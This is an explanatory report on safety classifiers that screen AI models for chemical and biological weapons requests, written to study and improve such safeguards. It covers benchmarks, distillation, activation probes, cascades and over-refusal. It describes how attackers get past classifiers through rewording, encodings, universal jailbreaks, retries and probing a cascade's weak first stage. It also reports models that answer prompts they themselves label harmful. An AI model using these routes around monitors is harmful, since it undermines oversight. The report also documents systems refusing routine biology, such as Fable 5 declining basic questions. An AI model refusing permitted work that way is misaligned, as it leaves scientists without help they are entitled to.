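*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared commercial and open-source guardrails with general language models simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. All six general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Among the guardrails, NVIDIA's NeMo, which itself used GPT-3.5, also caught every request, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70%, Lakera caught 63%, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard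 caught none.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard recognised some sophisticated jailbreaks but missed harmful questions asked directly, as well as requests in simple encodings. They had apparently learned to recognise disguises without learning what makes a request dangerous. Developers usually worry about the opposite weakness, and a test made up only of jailbreaks would not reveal that a classifier misses direct questions.

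The "bitter lesson" of the title is that general ability matters more than specialised design. Anthropic found that a smaller trained classifier beat a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This doesn't necessarily contradict the lesson, because the smaller classifier was also a general language model before its training. Together, the two results favour starting with a capable model and training it on the right examples. Mariaccia and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's classifiers, which weren't publicly available.

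The study also gives a reason to use a separate classifier, since it shows that models can recognise a request as harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts that it labelled harmful when asked to classify them, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

In *ChemGuard-MS*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of rewording chemistry requests. They took 13 compounds from official and scientific records of risky substances and 13 harmless controls, and put requests about each into 16 forms, including less widely spoken languages, unusual characters and academic framing. A useful classifier should block the requests about risky compounds and allow the matching requests about the controls, however they are worded.

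| Classifier | Risky compounds: requests allowed | Controls: requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 90.9% | 92.8% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 99.0% | 99.0% |

None of the three classifiers did much better than chance at telling risky compounds from controls, and Llama Guard blocked more requests about the controls than about the risky compounds. It seems to have reacted to the form of the request. In one format it blocked every translated request, risky or not, and after a change of characters it allowed only one of the 13 control requests. A test using only the risky compounds would have made this look like robustness.

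The sample is small, and the researchers' wider collection is mostly medicines and recreational drugs, so these figures don't predict how a classifier trained on a chemical-weapons rule would perform. But they show why every reworded harmful request in a test needs to be paired with a harmless request reworded the same way.

The study also shows that rewording a request can easily change its meaning and so invalidate the test. When the researchers translated requests into Amharic and back, only one of three requests for practical help kept its meaning, so they dropped Amharic.

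Shao and colleagues also built their own system, which assesses the compound and the requested action separately. It first converts unusual characters to ordinary ones, which removes one type of disguise before classification. A small trained model then classifies the request as asking for a description, safety advice, help making something or help obtaining it. In a test of 31,488 requests, the model correctly identified every request for making or obtaining a compound.

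The test was less varied than that number suggests, because the requests came from 64 templates filled in with 492 compounds. The researchers had also looked at the wording during development. A simpler method from the same study, which used an existing language tool to measure how similar requests were in meaning, caught 44 of 53 restricted requests in a first test but only 31 of 58 in a test with new phrasing.

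### What does partial protection do to a 50-step project?

The value of a classifier that blocks most but not all attacks depends on how many answers an attacker needs. Anthropic illustrated this with a 50-step project in which every step must succeed. It assumed that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one.

The best bounty participant had obtained full detail on six of the ten questions. Anthropic therefore gave the attacker a 60% chance of full detail at each step and, generously, half detail otherwise. The chance of completing one step is then

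0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77,

compared with 0.95 without safeguards. Over 50 independent steps, the chance of completing the project is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, without safeguards, and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with them. The classifiers have made success about 36,000 times less likely. Anthropic reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold from simulated runs of the same model.

Much of this reduction comes from assuming 50 steps. With ten steps, the reduction is only about eightfold. Anthropic calls the model illustrative and lists its simplifications, the most important of which is the assumption of independence.

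Suppose that the steps come in groups, and that within a group the attacker's method either gets full detail every time or half detail every time. The chance of full detail is still 60%, so the average success rate at each step is still 77%. Only the grouping changes:

| Steps that share one outcome | Chance of completing all 50 | Reduction compared with no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.0002% | 36,000-fold |
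| 5 | 0.06% | 127-fold |
| 10 | 0.6% | 13-fold |
| 50 | 4.6% | 1.7-fold |

In the last row, the attacker has a 60% chance of having a universal jailbreak, and the classifier offers almost no protection on average. The share of attacks blocked could be the same in all of these cases, so a developer can't use it to tell them apart.

The red-teaming results suggest that successes cluster. Of the 13 high-risk attacks on Anthropic's older system, four answered all eight questions. If each attack had an independent 50% chance on every question, only one in 37 of the attacks that answered at least six would have answered all eight. A success rate of about 85% per question would produce the observed four in 13. Most attempts succeed far less often, so a few methods must be far better than the rest, and an attacker who finds one will keep using it.

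Clustering isn't complete, though. In the 2025 bounty, far fewer reports contained an answer to the hardest question than to the easiest. An attacker whose project depends on the hardest question may not get an answer to it, even with a method that works on almost all the others.

Retries also weaken the protection. If the attacker can attempt each step twice, with an independent chance of success each time, the success rate per step rises from 0.77 to 0.947 with safeguards and from 0.95 to 0.9975 without. The chance of finishing all 50 steps becomes 6.6% with safeguards and 88% without, so safeguards reduce it about 13-fold instead of 36,000-fold. This assumes that the attacker can tell when a step has failed. A novice often can't, and a mistake early in a laboratory process may not show until much later.

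## What does a small classifier gain from a larger safety model?

Larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-positive rate, but a classifier has to read every conversation, so its running cost decides whether a company can use it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) gives illustrative rates, because the true ones depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models. At these rates, a company that spends $100 million a year running its main model would pay another $25 million for a large classifier, $2 million for a small one and $100,000 for a linear probe.

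A small classifier can perform more like a larger model if it is trained on that model's judgements or takes its activations as input. The developer can also send difficult cases to a larger model.

### Three things called distillation

Distillation means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of a larger one, the teacher, though people use the word for several methods. The training data might include a harmless question such as "how do I dilute bleach to clean a kitchen?"

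- The teacher can write the example. The developer asks it for harmless questions about household chemicals, and the label follows from the request.
- The teacher can label an example from elsewhere. It finds the bleach question in a collection of conversations and marks it harmless.
- The teacher can supply more than a label. It gives the question a 3% probability of being harmful, or writes out its reasoning, and the student learns to reproduce that.

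Anthropic's classifiers learn mainly from examples that a larger model wrote. Anthropic says the same labelled data can train other kinds of classifier, including linear probes. But the benefit of model-written examples is limited. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tested them on spam and honesty detection, starting from a few real positive examples. Adding model-written examples helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse.

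Open guard models, which any company can download and run, use all of these methods. WildGuard was trained on labels from GPT-4. HarmAug used a language model to write extra harmful prompts, then trained a small student on the probabilities that Llama Guard 3 gave them. GuardReasoner was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o and writes out its own reasoning before its verdict. This saves less compute, because the student has to generate the reasoning as well as read the conversation.

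### A loss with two targets

When the student learns from probabilities, the developer usually mixes them with ordinary yes-or-no labels. Write *z* for the student's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) and *u* for the teacher's. The loss is

*L* = α·BCE(*y*, σ(*z*)) + (1 − α)·*T*²·KL(σ(*u*/*T*) ‖ σ(*z*/*T*)).

The first term is the binary cross-entropy used earlier, with the yes-or-no or "hard" label *y*. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the student's probability *p* with the teacher's probability *q*, which is the soft label. The divergence is *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The weight α sets how much each label counts in training, and the temperature *T* moves both probabilities towards 0.5.

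Suppose the teacher's logit is 2. Its probability is σ(2) = 0.88, or σ(1) = 0.73 at a temperature of 2. The student's logit is 0, so its probability is 0.5, and the hard label is "harmful". The hard term is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. The divergence between 0.73 and 0.5 is 0.11, and multiplying it by *T*² = 4 gives 0.44. With α = 0.5, the total loss is 0.57.

The factor *T*² keeps the teacher's influence from fading at high temperatures. In this example, the hard label pushes the student's logit up with a strength of 0.50. The soft label's push is only 0.12 before it is multiplied by *T*² = 4, and 0.46 after.

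Training on the hard label alone would keep pushing the student's score towards 1, while training on the soft label alone would stop at the teacher's 0.88. The equal mixture settles at about 0.92, so the student ends up somewhat less confident than with the hard label alone.

Soft labels can carry more information when there are many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that assigns 70% to one class, 20% to another and 10% to a third. The smaller probabilities show the student which classes resemble each other. When the only classes are "harmful" and "harmless", soft labels add little besides the teacher's confidence. Soft labels over OpenAI's graded levels for biology would give a student more to learn from.

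### Soft labels against hard labels

Anthropic compared soft and hard labels on weapons data. It trained a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, using probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model as labels. It reports in a footnote, without figures, that hard labels from its synthetic data worked about as well.

Anthropic already had a label for every example, because it had asked for each one under a permitted or forbidden category. The teacher had probably learned from similar labels, so its probabilities may have added little. The student, a linear probe, may also have been too simple to use the extra detail in the teacher's probabilities. Anthropic trained it on about a quarter of the available exchanges and found that more didn't help.

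A teacher could still be useful despite this result. A developer with a million unlabelled customer conversations can't get the labels directly from a constitution, but a large classifier could supply them overnight. The small classifier would then benefit from having labels at all, whether they are probabilities or verdicts.

### Reading the larger model's activations

A probe also benefits from a larger model by using its activations, rather than by learning to imitate it. These activations already encode information about what a request means, because the main model needs that information to answer. Even for a 27-billion-parameter model, an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion by Anthropic's estimate, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

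Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that reuse the main model with separate classifiers on prompts about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. A probe that used about 0.1% as much compute as the main model performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%.

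The retrained last layer and some separate classifiers did equally well on the unfamiliar test prompts, but the retrained layer did worse on data resembling its training examples. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the large model's general understanding, which helps most with prompts unlike those in training.

However, a probe's scores for individual tokens are noisy. Suppose fifteen tokens in a harmless chemistry answer have a logit of −2 and one has a spurious logit of 8. If the system judged each token alone, that one would score almost 1 and stop the answer. The average logit over all sixteen is −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20, so the answer continues. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 2, the average would still be 2 and the score 0.88. Anthropic trains its probe on such averages. In use, it replaces them with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because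 the system then has to store only one number.

Anthropic combines the averaging with the weighted loss described earlier. At the temperature it used, τ = 1, a passage with an averaged logit of 2 gets about 55 times the weight of one at −2. Anthropic found that averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more.

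Averaging over a whole conversation is a mistake when the conversation is long. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's probes on cyberattack requests buried in software projects, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of them because the harmful request was a small part of the text. Taking the highest value of a running average instead cut the misses to 1.7%, but the probe then flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, since a longer text gives it more chances for a false alarm.

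The selected probe also uses short windows, but learns which tokens in each window matter. After training only on short prompts, it missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. Training only on short prompts was important because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

A probe also has to be maintained along with its model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a probe depends on how one version of a model arranges its activations. After an update, the probe's weights may pick out something else. A separate classifier reads text instead of activations, so a developer can move it to a new model more easily.

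### Different mistakes

Probes and separate classifiers tend to fail on different exchanges. Anthropic ranked jailbreak attempts by the scores of its probe and of two separate classifiers. The two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the stronger classifier's, although all three were trained on similar data. A likely reason is that the probe uses the main model's internal representation of the request, while a separate classifier has to interpret the text on its own.

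The Google DeepMind results show what such differences look like. They compare the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger model that received written instructions for spotting cyberattacks:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Direct attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
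| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe and Flash did equally well on direct requests. The probe was better at catching known jailbreaks and avoiding false positives on security questions, while Flash was much better at detecting attacks carried out through a conversation or a story. These results are from cybersecurity, so the strengths of each may not carry over to biology.

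Combining two classifiers can correct the mistakes of both. Anthropic's final system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the separate classifier's. Suppose a disguised weapons question gets a logit of 3 from the probe and −1 from the classifier. The combined logit is 1.2, which gives a score of 0.77, so the system catches the question at a threshold of 0.5. If a harmless virology question gets a logit of 1 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the combined score is 0.31 and the system allows the question.

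### What a small student loses

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for small student models. It describes a probe with about 350,000 weights, built for Beam, a Reflection AI model. Unlike a linear probe, the probe keeps a running memory of the conversation. Language models produced all its labels by dividing long sessions into passages and judging each one.

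With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages. The best of three large language models caught 72.7%. The probe was fast, but it had been trained to reproduce the judgments of a slower labelling system, which used several calls to work through a fixed set of policy questions. The large models judged each passage in a single call, so the probe beat them without outperforming its teacher.

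The probe's advantage was also mostly in locating the harmful passage within a session. It flagged 94.1% of sessions that contained such a passage, and the same large model flagged 92.6%. The two would perform nearly equally in a system that stops the whole session at the first alarm.

On single requests, the large models did better at low false-positive rates. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless ones. The model that was strongest on passages caught 57.6% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged only 0.13% of harmless ones. This comparison matters more for weapons classifiers because they have to keep false positives well below 1%.

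Small models can also miss rare categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared several guard models as possible teachers. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard rarely used the labels for self-harm and sensitive information, which were uncommon in the data, while the 8-billion-parameter version did. If dangerous virology is a tiny part of a student's training data, the student could miss most of it and still have a high average score.

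There is little evidence on specialist scientific requests. Anthropic set its probe and its separate classifiers to the same refusal rate, 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, but it doesn't report how many more. A false-positive rate measured on everyday chat can therefore hide errors that mainly affect chemists and biologists.

More training data can recover some of what a student loses, if the student is flexible enough. Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at a million labelled passages, whereas Anthropic's linear probe had stopped improving by a quarter of its dataset. Harmful sessions from deployment were also harder to catch than synthetic ones. At the strict setting, the probe caught 72.7% of the former and 92.1% of the latter.

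### Passing doubtful cases to a costlier model

Instead of making the small classifier as good as the large one, a developer can combine them in a cascade, like Anthropic's two-stage system. The average cost is

*C* = *c*₁ + *f*·*c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of traffic passed on.

The first stage of Anthropic's first cascade was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute was the obvious next step. Its replacement, a linear probe, uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to roughly 0.055. That agrees with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

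The final system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of Anthropic's single exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction comes from the cascade, because a newer second-stage classifier had already cut compute by a factor of three.

OpenAI gives its fast classifier an easier task than its reasoning model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the classifier first decides whether a conversation is about biology. If so, the reasoning model determines which level of OpenAI's biology rules applies and whether the user may see the answer. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 96.0% of biology conversations, and 73.7% of the conversations it passed on were about biology. The rest used some computation but did not by themselves cause any refusals.

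The first stage's misses are more serious, because they never reach the reasoning monitor. If the first stage forwards 96.0% of forbidden material and the monitor catches 83.8% of that, as it did on OpenAI's hard test, the pair catches about 80%. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI tested the stages on different conversations and real requests are mostly easier.

A topic classifier is harder to fool in one respect, because an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intention. But it also sends every homework question about cells to the larger model. Anthropic's probe screens for harm directly, so it can let most homework questions through, but a harmful request disguised as a harmless one may get past it.

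Google DeepMind's cascade accepts the probe's classification when its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends inputs with scores in between to a language model. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though Kramár and colleagues caution that the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack.

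Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a weaker classifier can improve on the stronger one alone, which they attribute to the two making different mistakes. Suppose the stronger classifier would wrongly block 100 harmless exchanges and correctly block 100 harmful ones. If the weaker one clears 40 of those harmless exchanges and two of the harmful ones before they reach the stronger one, false alarms fall from 100 to 60 and two harmful exchanges get through.

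An attacker can try to get past the cascade by looking for requests that the small classifier confidently scores as harmless. These requests never reach the second stage, so its strength makes no difference. Cunningham and colleagues raise this concern about their own results, which came from fixed prompts rather than from people attacking the cascade. Anthropic's later red teaming tested a probe-based cascade against adaptive attackers, and the results, described in the previous section, were good but sparse.

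Even a first stage that takes very little compute can slow a system down. When Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on the same processors as Beam with 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had its own processor, output fell by only 0.6%, but the extra processor costs money.

### Inherited blind spots

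A small classifier trained on a larger model's labels learns that model's mistakes as correct answers. How much harm this does depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

If a teacher mislabels one in ten questions about growing viruses at random, most similar questions still have the right label, and the student may learn the right rule from them. But if the teacher labels every question about one particular technique as harmless, the student has no correct example to learn from, and more labels from the same teacher won't help.

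Alfano and colleagues found signs that a student can correct scattered mistakes in the labels. They informally inspected passages labelled harmless that the probe had flagged in harmful sessions, and many did appear to contain harmful material. They didn't change the labels.

If the teacher also labels the test data, its systematic mistakes go unnoticed, because a student that copies it perfectly will score 100%. The CPU-based recipe therefore used Llama Guard to label only the training data. Llama Guard was the best of the teachers compared, but its macro-F1 on the recipe's benchmark was 0.517. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, gives every category equal weight, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. With a teacher this inaccurate, agreement with its labels would have been a poor measure of safety.

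*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found that soft labels can pass on what a teacher model has learned about examples the student has never seen. If the teacher trained on the test questions, the student's score may be inflated even though the developer kept those questions out of the student's training data.

Labels from people who haven't seen the teacher's outputs can repair some of this. In the earlier example, the teacher gave a question a probability of 0.88. Suppose the question is a permitted one about vaccines, and an expert labels it harmless. With equal weight on the expert and the teacher, the student settles at about 0.48, which is just far enough below a threshold of 0.5 to correct the decision. A developer who trusts the expert more than the teacher should raise α.

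Experts can't label a million exchanges, so a developer would do best to send them those on which a probe and a separate classifier disagree, along with a random sample. The random sample can catch cases where both classifiers make the same mistake. Borderline cases need expert labels too. Alfano and colleagues' labelling system leaves a passage unlabelled when its policy questions lead to conflicting verdicts. Those passages drop out of both the training loss and the test, so the reported accuracy probably overstates how well the probe handles the hardest material.

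Independent labels can't fill gaps in the written rules, though, because the experts apply those rules too.

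## Why do these classifiers block legitimate science, and what reduces it?

Suppose an AI system receives 10 million queries, ten of them harmful, and its classifier has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On average, the classifier will catch 9.5 harmful queries and wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 530 will be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million, which is about 500 times lower.

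Five thousand false alarms in 10 million queries don't fall evenly on users. Someone who wants help with a wedding speech will almost never set off a weapons classifier. If, for illustration, biology and chemistry make up 2% of the traffic, nearly all the false alarms fall on those 200,000 queries, and their false-positive rate is about 2.5%. A biologist who sends 40 of these queries a day would have a 64% chance of at least one wrongful block every day, assuming the blocks are independent. Any other small share gives a similar result.

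Blocks do more damage when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself, because one refusal can end the whole task. If each step of a harmless task had a 2.5% chance of being blocked, about 40% of 20-step tasks would be blocked at least once.

### What Anthropic's percentages measure

Anthropic has published three figures for ordinary traffic, and each measures something different:

- The prototype from the bug bounty refused 44% of traffic.
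- The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of traffic that the unguarded model already refused.
- The 2026 two-stage system refused 0.05% of traffic.

For every 10 million exchanges, that is 4.4 million refusals, 38,000 extra refusals and 5,000 refusals. The improvement is real, but the figures don't form a single trend, because the middle one is an increase in refusals rather than a total and comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons.

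All three are also averages over everyone who uses the system. Anthropic found a false-positive rate of 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions and 1.5% on easier ones. If one exchange in 10,000 is about graduate-level chemistry, blocking 26% of those exchanges adds 0.0026 percentage points to the overall rate.

### Alarming words

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle realistic laboratory analysis. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 red-team tasks, which look like ordinary research but contain a hazard that can be found only by analysing the attached data. The study tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent, running each combination three times on every task.

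The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the red-team tasks, which concealed hazards. Nearly every system refused a larger share of the routine tasks. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, describes his "daily experience" of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration."

Wintermute and colleagues think the systems were reacting to wording. The routine tasks were full of terms like "pathogen", while the specialists had kept obvious warning words out of the red-team tasks. The researchers also cite a correlation of 0.91 across systems between the refusal rates for the two kinds of task, but that is weaker evidence, because it would also appear if some companies were stricter about everything. The comparison also disadvantages filters that read only the request, since they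 can't detect a hazard hidden in a data file. Still, a safeguard that blocks published research more often than disguised threats distinguishes poorly between them.

Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model started work. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Because the providers don't reveal what their filters contain, the benchmark can't show how many of the blocks came from a classifier.

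LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* therefore tested six openly available guard models alone, on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones. These are the clearest results it gives:

| Guard | Concealed hazards caught | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | More than 50% |
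| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

These results come from a company's blog post and a small sample. If Llama Guard 4 couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart, it would still do this well by chance about 6% of the time. The guards are general-purpose models, and several weren't designed for biology, so the results don't apply to classifiers that a laboratory has trained on a weapons constitution.

Five of the six guards refused a plan to control malaria by altering mosquitoes, and four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. Five also refused work on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, which isn't infectious. Llama Guard 4's category for weapons of mass destruction flagged legitimate research 34 times and concealed hazards three times. It caught the hazards mainly under a category for the misuse of computer code, apparently because the tasks contained scripts and sequence files, so its 76% figure is a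 poor measure of whether it recognises biological danger.

Mistral's Shieldstral gave the legitimate tasks an average score of 0.072 and the hazardous ones 0.005. It scored the hazardous task higher in only 41% of random pairs of one hazardous and one legitimate task. A developer can't fix this by moving the threshold, because a classifier that ranks requests in the wrong order will block too many legitimate requests or miss too many hazardous ones at every setting.

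Refusal rates vary with the task as well as with the names in the request. For ordinary human proteins in *RefusalBench*, the four Anthropic models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. For proteins from dangerous pathogens, the same models refused 35% of requests to write analysis code and all requests for other kinds of task. This suggests a filter that responds to the activity as well as the organism. However, Weidener and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, so words like "design" may have triggered the refusals instead.

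### Doubtful labels

GPT-OSS Safeguard's written reasoning shows how an unclear rule produces a false positive. LatchBio gave the model a rule that allowed defensive biology as long as the work gave no meaningful help towards a weapon. The model recognised the malaria project as defensive but refused it, reasoning that any specific engineering design gives meaningful help.

The rule doesn't specify which consideration takes priority, so human labellers could also disagree about this project. A classifier trained on their mixed labels would give it a mid-range score, which is enough to block it where the threshold is low.

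### A margin on purpose

Some false positives are intentional. Anthropic describes a safety margin around the dual-use material that Fable 5's classifier should catch. The classifier blocks requests in this margin even though they are very likely harmless.

A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the cost of answering it if it is, and *c* the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

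*pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(*c* + *H*).

If *H* is 10,000 times *c*, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that limit are innocent.

The answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of *H* to *c*, which nobody has measured. If *H* were 10 million times *c*, the same rule would block even an average query from the opening example, where one query in a million is harmful, and the developer would do better to switch the system off. An argument from catastrophic harm therefore justifies blocking any query unless it includes an estimate of how likely answering the query is to lead to a catastrophe.

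### Requests that the text can't settle

The vaccine maker and the attacker in the toy example sent identical requests, so no classifier that reads only text can tell them apart. Real tasks can be almost as ambiguous. One routine task in *BioSecBench-Refusal* asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom research. The request has to name the toxin, and it involves methods that someone could also use for harm.

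For this reason Wintermute and colleagues don't treat every refusal of a routine task as an error. They think developers and institutions should choose how much risk to accept, and that the choice may reasonably differ between a public chatbot and a platform for verified scientists. But they note that a system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that published the methods.

### Does catching more require blocking more?

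For a given classifier it does, but the trade-off differs widely between systems. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, to check a model's answer for harmful content. A model's risk score is the average percentage of these questions that a panel of AI judges answered "yes".

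Of the 26 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but refused the most harmless prompts, 21.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% but had a risk score of 66.3. The trade-off can be less steep than these two models suggest. OpenAI's o1 refused 5.2% of harmless prompts, about a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, with a moderately higher risk score of 21.7. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and only 37 of the adversarial prompts concerned chemistry and 30 biology, so the test is better evidence about the general trade-off between risk and needless refusals than about weapons classifiers.

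Claude Opus 4.7's Youden's J on *RefusalBench* fell only because the model refused more harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about 33% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, while Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. Between versions 4.6 and 4.7, 23 prompts changed from usually answered to usually refused, 21 of them about human proteins, and none changed the other way. All three versions refused every dual-use prompt, so refusing more could not raise the score. The change may have made the model better at refusing disguised requests, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

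Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 plainly harmful prompts, five times each. Grok 4.20 and the Anthropic models refused all 75 attempts, but Grok 4.20 refused only 3.0% of the requests about human proteins. Low refusal rates don't always mean that a model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, however. Three models that refused almost none of the human-protein requests also refused only one of the 75 harmful attempts.

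Flagging requests by the organism or toxin they name helps on one of the two biology benchmarks and hurts on the other. *RefusalBench* keeps the task the same and changes the target, so a filter that only flagged the names of all listed organisms and toxins would perfectly separate dual-use requests from benign ones. On *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the same filter would block much of the routine work and miss most of the concealed hazards. A developer who tuned a classifier to only one of these benchmarks could make it worse in practice.

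### Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that under 5% of sessions were affected, but that figure, like the averages above, was diluted by users who never asked about biology.

News outlets quickly reported the refusals, as in The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), describes tests by the technology site The Verge. Fable 5 declined to describe a cell membrane, say what mitochondria are, or explain what causes hay fever and how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "what is DNA?" Opus 4.8 fully answered most of the questions that Fable 5 declined. Fable 5 answered questions about chemistry and cybersecurity much more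 often.

The restriction was more awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model as a tool for drug discovery. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Over the following weeks, users complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), and the over-blocking became a running joke.

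Anthropic defended the broad classifier by arguing that it let people in other fields use the model immediately, while misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It cited a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In the earlier calculation's terms, the company judged *H* to be enormous and accepted many small losses *c*.

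Critics dispute the estimate of *H*. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants special restrictions must show an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit. The biologist also thinks Anthropic overrates intelligence as a bottleneck, because progress in biology depends on slow experiments that reasoning can't replace. If that is true of curing diseases, it should also limit how much a model helps someone make a weapon.

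The biologist also complains that outsiders can't inspect the tests behind Anthropic's risk claims. The biologist instead looked through a public Anthropic benchmark for data analysis in biology and reported finding several errors within an hour, including a question about a "human organ" whose data came from mice. These errors don't show that the weapons tests are faulty, since those tests are separate and different people may have written them. The post also offers no alternative to Anthropic's estimate of the risk.

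The point about inspection is harder to dismiss, because the public has to take the main reason for the broad block largely on trust. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the chemical and biological risk assessment for the later Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a nearly final version of the model to assess for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks.

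The August revision cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It was based on a constitution that describes permitted uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic says users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and that health professionals will get more help with clinical work.

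The 85% drop is relative, so if the first classifier had blocked 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would block about 14. Anthropic changed the rule and the training data together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from forbidding less and how much from a classifier that makes finer distinctions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* gives the same 85% for the later Fable 5.1, which looks like the August result repeated rather than a further reduction.

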